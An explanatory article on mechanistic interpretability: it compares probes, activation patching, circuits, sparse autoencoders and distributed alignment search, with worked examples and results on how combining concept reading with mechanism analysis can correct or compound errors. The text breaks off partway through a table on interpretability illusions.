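# Does combining concept reading with mechanism analysis correct or compound the errors of each?

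## Reading concepts, analysing mechanisms, and the ways of combining them

Interpretability is machine-learning research into what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and how it learns. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers the network uses to compute its output, but doesn't label what any of them means. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of that meaning. Most now work on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

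Concept reading infers from a network's internal numbers which concept the network represents, for instance that a text is toxic or that a statement is false. Mechanism analysis finds which components of the network compute a behaviour, and how. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the two by their starting point. Concept-based researchers start from a role and look for components that fill it, while reverse engineers start from components and look for their roles. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make nearly the same distinction between semantic interpretation (what a model represents) and algorithmic interpretation (which operations it performs on those representations). A combined method is any procedure that uses both concept reading and mechanism analysis. Each approach makes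 its own kinds of errors, and whether combining them corrects or compounds those errors is an open question.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sentence that reports an incident of harassment, quotes the offending message word for word, and continues with "The platform". A language model may well predict "removed" as the next word. Because "removed" isn't toxic, the prediction alone doesn't show whether the model represents the quoted message as toxic, or whether that representation affects the prediction.

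### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called an activation for every token of the text. GPT-2 medium, a small early model, has 24 layers, and each of its activations contains 1,024 numbers.

A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both kinds add their output to the vector already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum. In words, and leaving aside some rescaling:

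activation at layer L = input embedding + outputs of all attention heads and MLPs in layers 1 to L

The input embedding is the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Because each activation is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of separate components. In the harassment sentence, the activation at "platform" contains whatever the attention heads carried over from the quoted insult, plus whatever the MLPs computed from it.

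### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. To build one for toxicity, a researcher runs the model on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, stores the activations h from one layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for toxic texts and low for harmless ones. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation extends along it.

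Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to detect toxicity from the activations of GPT-2 medium. They used 561,808 comments with toxicity labels and averaged the last layer's activations over each comment. After training on nine tenths of the comments, the probe reached 94% accuracy on the rest. That figure needs a baseline, because if nine comments in ten were harmless, labelling every comment harmless would score 90%. Barez and colleagues also describe a control task that trains the same kind of probe on random labels. Only the margin over that control counts as evidence about the activations, since a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

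Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. It is also uncertain which information the probe has picked up. When Lee and colleagues compared their probe direction with the model's vocabulary, the closest words were mostly obscenities. The probe may therefore partly detect swearing, so a harassing message full of swear words would activate it whether or not the model had represented any harassment.

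Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it does, gives causal evidence. Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe direction from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The average toxicity score, from an automated rater, fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with little loss of fluency, so the direction does affect the output. But the last layer feeds directly into the scores for the next word, and subtracting a direction close to the obscenities lowers their scores more or less by arithmetic. The result does not show whether anything the earlier layers computed about the *input* shapes the reply.

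The same experiments show that a model can retain a representation but use it less. Lee and colleagues used the probe to find vectors inside the MLPs that promote toxic words. They then retrained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred continuations relative to dispreferred ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors were almost unchanged; the retrained model activated them less. Anyone who checked only whether the vectors were present would have judged the two models equally toxic.

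### Circuits

Mechanism analysis starts from how a model's components affect its output. Its basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation, or part of it, with its value from another input and measures the change in output. For the harassment sentence, a researcher would write a version in which the quoted message is friendly, run the model on both versions, and copy one attention head's output from the friendly run into the hostile one. If "removed" then becomes less likely relative to "shared", for example, that head helps to produce the reply.

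A large model has too many components to patch one at a time, so researchers often use attribution instead. Attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a chosen number, such as an output score, usually by using gradients. The estimate takes little compute but is rough, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and attribution extrapolates from that to a full replacement. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the approximation is adequate.

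A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. Researchers usually test the claim by measuring faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains when they leave only the circuit intact. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues which implies that a circuit with a high score can match the model's average performance over a dataset but match it poorly on individual inputs.

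The larger weakness is that a circuit shows which parts matter but not what they represent. Suppose patching picks out five attention heads responsible for "removed". They might carry the fact that the quote is an insult, or only the fact that the sentence concerns a complaint. Different twin sentences could separate those readings, but the researcher has to think of them first. Sharkey and colleagues describe working out what the parts represent as a loop of intuition and custom experiments, and note that automated circuit discovery stops before this step.

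*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field's progress as a sequence of three questions: whether a model encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and which algorithm leads from input to output. Probing addresses the first question and patching the second. Answering the third requires knowing both which components matter and what they represent, and neither a probe nor a circuit alone shows both.

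### Learned features

Part of the difficulty lies in the units. Single neurons are poor ones, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a substitute. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f is that direction's strength on the given input, and b is a constant vector. Nearly all the f's are zero. Training balances the accuracy of the rewriting against the number of directions used. A dictionary feature is one of these directions, together with its strength on a given input. Researchers commonly label a feature from the texts on which it is strongest, so a feature that is strongest on abuse gets the label "insult".

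A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation. It is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features represent what the MLP does and not only what an activation contains. A cross-layer transcoder also helps reproduce the outputs of later MLP layers.

Dictionaries need no labelled examples, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but their features depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a good deal, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour.

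The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. A general feature can also stay at zero on inputs where it should be active, because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which isn't active on "short" when "short" has its own feature. Similarly, a "toxic text" feature could stay at zero on the slur in the harassment report.

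### Four ways of combining

The simplest combination is independent cross-checking, in which a researcher tests a finding from one method with another that works differently. For example, a probe might yield a toxicity direction w for the harassment sentence. The researcher can then erase that direction, by subtracting from each activation its component along w, and see whether the model still predicts "removed". Barez and colleagues, who call this test amnesic probing, caution that if the prediction survives, the model may still hold the same information in a redundant copy elsewhere. In general, they favour using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

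The value of such a check depends on what the two methods share. Suppose a probe and a patching experiment use the same collection of comments, in which every toxic comment happens to contain a swear word. The probe learns to detect swearing, and the patching experiment, which swaps sentences with swear words for sentences without them, finds the components that respond to swearing. The two methods then agree even though both are wrong about toxicity.

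Another combination uses learned features as the nodes of a circuit. Transcoders replace the MLPs, and attribution runs between dictionary features instead of between heads and layers. The result is an attribution graph, which shows dictionary features and their estimated influences on one another and on a chosen target for one prompt. For the harassment sentence, the graph might show a feature labelled "insult" feeding into one labelled "content moderation", which in turn raises the score of "removed". Labelled nodes address the circuit's lack of meaning, but they also make the circuit depend on one dictionary. A wrong label leads to a misreading of every path through its feature, and any computation that the dictionary fails to reproduce is assigned to error nodes, which remain unexplained.

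An attribution graph normally targets the score of the next word. A graph for the word "removed" may reveal little about how the model came to represent the insult, which need not show in the reply at all. Palit and colleagues therefore make a probe score the target, so that the graph traces whatever made the toxicity probe fire. The resulting circuit shows where the probe's signal comes from but does not correct the probe's errors. If the probe reacts to swearing, the graph will accurately show how the model detects swearing but mislabel it as toxicity. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that claims from probes still need causal tests when attribution accompanies them.

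Supervised search for a causal subspace combines concept reading and mechanism analysis most closely. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS looks for a subspace of activations where patching acts like changing a hypothesised variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning a different set of coordinates for the same vector.

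A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the coordinates matter. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds the first input. She runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in the value of h₁ from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network should now output "true", as it does when both inputs are true. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false" and the guess fails, even though the network does encode the first input. If she rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before patching, its first coordinate is exactly the first input, x₁. Swapping that coordinate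 brings h₁ + h₂ to 1.88, and the output is "true". DAS finds such rotations by gradient descent, using the hypothesised algorithm's output as the target for each swap.

For the harassment sentence, the hypothesised variable would be whether the quote is an insult, and the search would look for a subspace that changes the reply as predicted when it is swapped between the hostile and friendly versions. The researcher must supply the hypothesis, and even a perfect score does not establish what the subspace encodes. In a language task that Geiger and colleagues studied, DAS found a perfect match for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words and did not separately encode the relation between them. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers also dispute whether patching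 with DAS can produce illusory mechanisms.

### Correcting errors and compounding them

A combined method corrects errors if it beats both its best single part and a simple baseline at equal effort. It compounds them if it does worse, or if it only adds confidence that the results don't support. If it only ties with its best part and its users know this, it wastes some effort but neither corrects nor compounds errors.

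The combination has to be compared with its best part, because a graph that improves on a poor circuit may still perform worse than the probe inside it. The simple baseline is needed because a list of swear words, or asking the model whether the quote is toxic, might outperform both elaborate methods. Effort has to be equal because an analyst who spends a week with a probe and a circuit will probably find more than one who spends a day with the probe. Where the aim is to help a human investigator, the comparison should measure uplift, which is how much more successful the same investigator is with the tool than without it.

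Controls with a known answer are also useful. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for two psychological causes of jealousy and, as a placebo, a direction for the day of the week, which should not affect how jealous a character seems. If the procedure had found an equally strong mechanism for the weekday, its results would not have been evidence about jealousy.

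Agreement between methods is useful evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher screens 1,000 claims of the form "this direction represents toxicity and affects the reply", and one in ten is true. Each method has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100 true claims, and a false-positive rate of 20%, so it also flags 180 of the 900 false ones.

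| What the researcher accepts | Real candidates | False candidates | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive from one method | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Agreement of two methods with independent errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Agreement of two methods that share half their errors | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Agreement of two methods that share all their errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Requiring two independent methods to agree doubles the share of accepted claims that are right, but it also excludes 16 real candidates. When one method flags a candidate and the other does not, the probability that the candidate is real returns to its starting value of one in ten (16 of 160).

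If two methods share all their errors, they always give the same result, and the second adds no information. A researcher who takes them for independent will put 64% confidence in claims that are right 31% of the time. The combination compounds the error by doubling her confidence without new evidence, even though no single result has become less accurate. Partial sharing can also remove most of the gain, as it does in the 40% row, where the second method's result is copied from the first in half of all cases and independent in the rest.

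The base rate matters as much. With thousands of dictionary features to choose from, far fewer than one candidate in ten may be real. If only one in a hundred is, a candidate that both methods support is real only 14% of the time, even when their errors are independent.

Unlike a cross-check, an attribution graph of learned features depends on a chain of steps that must all succeed. The dictionary has to contain the relevant feature, its label has to fit, the attribution has to give it the right weight, and the researcher has to keep it when she simplifies the graph. If each of the four steps keeps 90% of the correct findings, and the losses are independent, the chain keeps 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Shared errors do less harm here than in a cross-check. A researcher who knows only that each step is 90% reliable can place the reliability of the whole chain between 60%, if the failures never overlap,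 and 90%, if the same findings fail at every step. Intervening on the original model at the end of the chain can catch some of the failures, provided the intervention does not rely on the same dictionary and labels.

Researchers differ in what they expect from combining concept reading with mechanism analysis. Palit and colleagues are hopeful, and present tracing probe scores as a way to audit what models represent in more detail. Davies and Khakzar think one framework could cover both semantic and algorithmic interpretation. The sceptics include Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the field's current criteria allow several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, whether a researcher looks first for the circuit or for the algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues consider learned features an imperfect way to divide up a network and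 current circuit discovery methods inadequate, though they expect significant benefits from a better pipeline.

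## Mathematical results on what each method can establish

Mathematics can settle the part of this disagreement that concerns what a kind of evidence could show even with perfect measurements. One proof shows that reading activations is not, in general, enough to determine what an intervention will do. Another shows that interventions do not identify a single mechanism if the researcher may freely choose how to translate activations into concepts.

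### From correlation to effect

Researchers often find dictionary features by observation and then intervene on them. They run the model on many prompts, rank the features by how closely each one's strength follows some behaviour, and pick the highest-ranked. Then they steer the model with these features or ablate them (set their strength to zero). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether the ranking predicts what the intervention will do.

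In Guo and colleagues' opening example, the language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The feature-importance method FDFI selects 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changes the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, though that edit is a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

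The proof that observation isn't enough is short. Let h be the activation and F(h) the output score that the later layers compute from it. Suppose that h₁ measures swearing and h₂ measures toxicity, and that in the researcher's collection of comments the two always have the same value. Now compare two possible versions of the later layers:

F(h) = h₁
G(h) = h₂

F and G give the same output on every comment, so every correlation, probe coefficient and significance test is the same too. But adding 1 to h₁ raises F by 1 and leaves G unchanged. A researcher who knows only the activations and outputs cannot tell which version she has, so she cannot predict what steering along h₁ will do.

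The general argument has the same form. Let V be the set of all directions along which the observed activations differ from one another. Pick a direction ζ at right angles to V and any observed activation h*, and define:

G(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h*)

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so F and G are observationally identical. An intervention that adds a vector u changes G by ζ · u more than it changes F. If u lies even partly outside V, scaling ζ can make that difference any number at all, positive or negative. So the observations fix neither the size of the intervention's effect nor its sign. (In the swearing example V is the line h₁ = h₂, and ζ is the vector (−1, 1).)

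This result assumes that the later layers are unknown and could be any function that differs from the true one by a linear term. A researcher who has the model's weights knows the actual function F and can compute its slope in any direction, so the result counts against methods that ignore this information, not against interpretability in general.

It also depends on there being some directions along which the observed activations don't vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The differences among eleven points span at most ten directions, in a space with thousands. It is therefore unsurprising that, in the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside the observed directions. They note that this describes their sample, and that a much larger set of prompts might cover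 far more of the space.

### Three sources of disagreement between a probe and an intervention

More prompts would not make a probe coefficient equal to an effect, however. The second result of Guo and colleagues compares two predictions for the same edit. One is the probe-implied change, which is the probe's coefficient multiplied by the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. The other is the first-order effect, which is the edit multiplied by the gradient of the output, averaged over prompts. This is the quantity that attribution computes, and it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

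probe-implied change − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because a probe fits one straight line across all prompts, while a gradient measures the slope at each prompt. For example, if an activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at each of them.

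The omitted-variable term arises when an edit changes fewer or more variables than normally change together. In the network G above, the output is h₂, but a probe on h₁ has a coefficient of 1 because h₁ and h₂ rise together in the data. Steering h₁ alone has no effect on the output. The same error occurs across token positions, because a probe on the last token implies that editing an earlier token changes nothing, whatever the edit's actual effect.

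The edit-gradient covariance matters only when the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. It varies in ablation, which removes a lot where a feature is strong and nothing where it is zero. Suppose the activation is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is its square divided by 4. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so multiplying them gives a predicted change of −0.5. But the edit is −2 where the gradient is 1 and zero where the gradient is 0, so the average first-order effect is −1.

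| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | First-order effect | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (x, x) | the second number | add 1 to the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The examples come from Guo and colleagues, except for the actual change, which is calculated by comparing each output before and after the edit. In the ablation example, the probe's estimate is exactly right and the gradient's estimate is twice the true effect. The formula measures a probe's distance from the first-order effect, which can differ from its distance from the true effect.

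It also covers only probes that predict the model's own output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. A toxicity probe trained on human labels predicts whether people would label a text toxic. To infer a change in the model's reply from this probe, a researcher must also assume how the labels relate to the output, and that assumption may add errors.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four open models, using one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks ranged from naming capital cities to two-digit subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The first column of figures below gives the median size of the first-order effect, as a share of the probe coefficient, for steering with features that FDFI selected. The other columns give how often each prediction had the right sign when ablating a single feature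 changed the output.

| Model | First-order effect as a share of probe coefficient | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

When they instead chose the features with the largest probe coefficients, those coefficients were roughly 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering. Choosing features this way favours coefficients that are large by chance, but they estimated the coefficients again on fresh prompts before making this comparison.

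The 17–35% sign accuracy is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mostly because the scoring rule counts a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, roughly three in ten or more of the FDFI-selected cases had a noticeable first-order effect but a probe-implied change of zero or nearly zero, almost always because the feature was never active at the last token, the only one the probe covered. Where neither prediction was negligible, the probe and the gradient had the same sign in 217 of 331 cases, or about two thirds. Such a probe therefore often yields no usable prediction, and the predictions it does yield are moderately informative about direction but badly wrong about size. Probes that covered several positions had fewer zero or near-zero predictions but still overstated the effects overall.

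Small groups of prompts also make coefficients noisy, and noise alone can inflate them. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where every true coefficient equalled the first-order effect and only sampling noise separated the two. None of 20,000 simulated medians was as low as the real one in any of the models. The evidence is weaker for individual features, because the gap was statistically clear in only 227 of 756 cases. Both the coefficient and the effect clearly differed from zero in 141 cases, and in 27 of these, about one in five, the coefficient had the wrong sign.

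The gap also affects which features a researcher would choose. In 28 comparisons, the gradient gave its top rank to the feature with the largest actual steering effect 16 times, FDFI did so 3 times, and the probe coefficient once. Sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by coefficient in every model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. This is partly expected, because the gradient estimates a feature's effect, the other two methods measure something else, and the comparison judges them by effect.

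Concept reading is still a good way to find candidate features among thousands, but these results support adding mechanism analysis to check claims about what happens when someone steers or ablates those features. Any such claim needs evidence about that particular intervention, and with access to the weights, this evidence takes little compute to gather.

### What a first-order effect leaves out

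Guo and colleagues found that gradients almost perfectly matched the actual effects of steering when they moved activations by a quarter of a standard deviation. But gradients should match the effects of steering when the change is tiny, and in the median case, steering by that amount changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

For larger edits, which steered by as much as each feature's highest observed strength, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95–98% of the FDFI-selected features, compared with 65–83% for the coefficient. Steering of this size changed the first word of the model's answer in 5–22% of cases. At five times that strength, the first word changed in 30–68%, and the gradient was off by more than half its own size for about two thirds to three quarters of the features. The approximation therefore gets worse over the range where steering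 begins to change what the model writes, so a researcher who wants a visible change has to run the intervention itself.

First-order effects also do not show whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or one of several parallel routes to it. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, both may have small gradients, because slightly reducing one leaves the answer unchanged.

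### Searching freely for a mechanism

Ablating a feature tests one direction, which the dictionary supplied. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for the subspace where a hypothesised variable lies. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions have matching effects in both. The original DAS experiments used rotations as maps, but the general definition allows other kinds.

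Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows if the map may be any invertible function. Every algorithm that solves a task then fits every network that solves it, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
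- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, for each variable of the algorithm to have one of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

These conditions are easy for a language model to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it rarely fails in practice.

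The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since the activation retains the whole input, the map can identify that input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and write it into one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map returns an activation from which the rest of the network produces the output the algorithm prescribes. The map therefore does the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

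The AND network from the previous section is small enough to show this. It stores its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, in rotated form, and outputs "true" if the sum of its two hidden numbers exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher believes that it first computes m, which is 1 if the inputs match and 0 if they differ, and then outputs m AND x₁. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs. She uses the following map:

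| Input that produced the activation | Coordinates after mapping (m, x₁) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

She runs the network on (1, 0) and swaps in m = 1 from (0, 0). The coordinates become (1, 1), the inverse map turns them into the activation for the input (1, 1), and the network outputs "true", as her algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so her algorithm gets a perfect score even though it includes a step, checking whether the inputs match, that the network never performs. She could not have got this score with a rotation, because the same swap would have to push the sum above 1.8 and no rotation takes it beyond about 1.35.

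Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps, which the existence proof does not show. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of inputs and learns to report whether the pairs match, meaning that the inputs are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. They then looked for a variable in the trained network that holds each pair's equality. They scored each map by how often the network, after a swap, gave the output that the algorithm would give. With rotations, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variable sits earlier in the network. With flexible maps, the score was almost perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variable was. The most flexible map still scored above 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

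They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the two largest models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn to do this. A flexible map still matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to master the task at around training step 3,000, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

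Their maps did not always succeed. In the equality task, no map they trained found a variable for the identity of the first input. Scores stayed near 50%, although the information seems to be in the activations. They suspect that their map was too small. A map trained on sentences with one set of names also failed when they tested it on another set. In their main experiments, the maps had generalised to unseen test sentences even for random networks, so testing with new names exposed a failure that an ordinary split between training and test data did not.

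### Whether the choice of map belongs to the explanation

One response to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is that nobody should have expected an unrestricted map to be informative. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. On their account, the statement "this network implements that algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies that class. The theorem then covers the case where every translation is permitted, which is a good reason to permit fewer and to state which ones.

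An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the choice is hard. The natural circuit for comparing two pairs of inputs checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another circuit checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs. No part of it checks the second pair, but its two values together determine whether that pair matches, so a simple relabelling turns it exactly into the natural circuit.

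The relabelling makes interventions more complicated. Setting the first result to *match* means fixing one value in the natural circuit, but in the other circuit it also means replacing the function that computes the answer with one that ignores the first pair. According to Geiger and colleagues, whether a researcher should accept such an operation as evidence depends on what she wants the explanation for. Looser rules about mapping also allow more claims about what a system represents, perhaps too many.

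Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for preferring linear maps. First, later parts of a network can easily read out information that lies along a direction. Second, researchers have found linear structure for causal variables in many language-model tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and syntax, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the studies they list all assume that a linear map will find the variable if it is there. Some smaller networks do represent variables non-linearly. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and one linear subspace cannot separate the two.

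Sutter and colleagues take a position close to this one, recommending linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Without such a reason, a researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so. Probing researchers faced the same problem earlier and never agreed on how powerful a probe can be before it learns the concept on its own. Some of their controls also apply here, such as checking whether the method succeeds on random labels.

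The reply therefore works as a definition, because it stops the theorem from making causal abstraction empty. It leaves the practical question open, because it relies on an assumption about encoding that the causal test cannot check by itself. Linearity does not guarantee a sound result either, since a swap within a linear subspace can change the output along directions that the model does not normally use.

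### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the map reduces the number of explanations that pass, but more than one may remain. Méloux and colleagues found this in small networks. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of that work, several algorithms can align with the same network, and one algorithm can align with several different subspaces of it.

For the AND network, four algorithms compute a single true-or-false value from the two inputs and then combine it with x₁ to get the answer, if a value and its negation count as the same. The intermediate value can be x₂ itself, the final answer, whether the inputs match, or whether x₁ implies x₂. All four algorithms pass the swap test when the map is unrestricted.

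Allowing only rotations eliminates the descriptions based on matching and on implication, which leaves two. In one, the hidden layer still holds x₂ separately and the network combines the inputs later. In the other, the hidden layer already contains the answer, because a swap along one direction transfers the answer from one input to another. More data would not help the researcher choose, because she already knows every number in the network. She could say that both descriptions are true at different levels of detail, or add a criterion, for example that a variable counts as computed only after the non-linear step.

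One behaviour can have many circuits for a simpler reason, which is redundancy. Suppose a network carries out ten steps and has two copies of the component for each step, either of which is enough. A circuit needs at least one copy per step, so 3¹⁰, or 59,049, circuits are perfectly faithful. Requiring the smallest possible circuit still leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. These circuits contain different components but all describe the same ten steps, so this non-uniqueness is milder than a disagreement about the algorithm. It still matters a great deal to someone who wants to disable the behaviour by removing its circuit.

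Some ambiguity may be unavoidable, because explanations idealise. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs correctly except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. A researcher can say that the network implements comparison but misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly implements a slightly different function that includes the exception. Only the first description counts the network's answer as a mistake. But the second fits the behaviour better, so a researcher who chooses the first has to justify it on other grounds, such as simplicity or better predictions.

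### Errors that a second method can and cannot remove

A probe finds associations, and inferring effects from them takes guesswork that mechanism analysis can remove. When h₁ and h₂ always move together, no probe can show which of them the later layers use. A gradient can, because it is computed from the weights and does not need a prompt on which the two differ. It can also show the effects of edits at token positions that the probe does not cover. In both cases, mechanism analysis adds information that the probe lacks, so it can correct the probe's errors.

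However, the researcher cannot tell from the gradient whether h₁ stands for swearing or toxicity. To find out, they still need toxic comments without swear words or friendly comments that contain them.

Concept reading can in turn help mechanism analysis by narrowing down the variables worth testing. How much it helps depends on whether the two methods make the same assumption about encoding. In the AND network, a linear probe cannot detect whether the inputs match, because no straight line separates the matching pairs from the others. The search over rotations also rejects matching as a variable, and both results are right. But a probe with its own hidden layer detects matching perfectly, and an unrestricted map then leads to the same wrong conclusion, that matching plays a causal role. In both cases the two methods agree because of what the researcher assumed about encoding, so their agreement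 is not independent confirmation.

The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. If a network encodes a concept in a curved or layered form, a linear probe and a linear search may both miss it, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the concept is absent. Changing the assumption is therefore more informative than adding another method that shares it. A researcher can repeat the analysis with maps of increasing complexity, run it on a network with random weights, and test it on names or topics that were not used to fit the map. If a map scores well on the random network, that score reflects the map's own capacity, and its score on the trained model means little unless it is higher.

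A shared dictionary causes a similar problem. Guo and colleagues compared probe coefficients with gradients for directions from the same SAE, and their interventions did not change the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reproduce. A gradient can show that a feature has no effect, but not that the dictionary has split one concept over several features or missed it altogether. Whether learned features are better units than random directions is a separate empirical question. For some of their models, they repeated the analysis with a second dictionary of a different size and again found coefficients far larger than the effects. That makes it unlikely that one faulty dictionary produced the gap, but both dictionaries were SAEs, so they would share any faults common to SAEs.

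## Interventions that change the output along directions the model does not use

Limiting DAS to linear maps rules out lookup tables, but it still allows false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a single direction can change a model's output just as a hypothesis predicts, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion.

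Patching along a direction the model does not use can change the output when that direction mixes two parts. The causally disconnected part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The dormant part could affect the output but has nearly the same value for every input. Patching along either part alone does not change the output. When a researcher patches along the mixed direction, the size of the change depends on how much the disconnected part differs between the two inputs. Some of that change goes into the dormant part, which then alters the output.

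### A three-unit network

The simplest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the value from x = 3 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections of the two activations onto v are 1/√2 and 3/√2. They differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1), giving (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 · 1 + 1 = 3.

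| Patch from x = 3 into x = 1 | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
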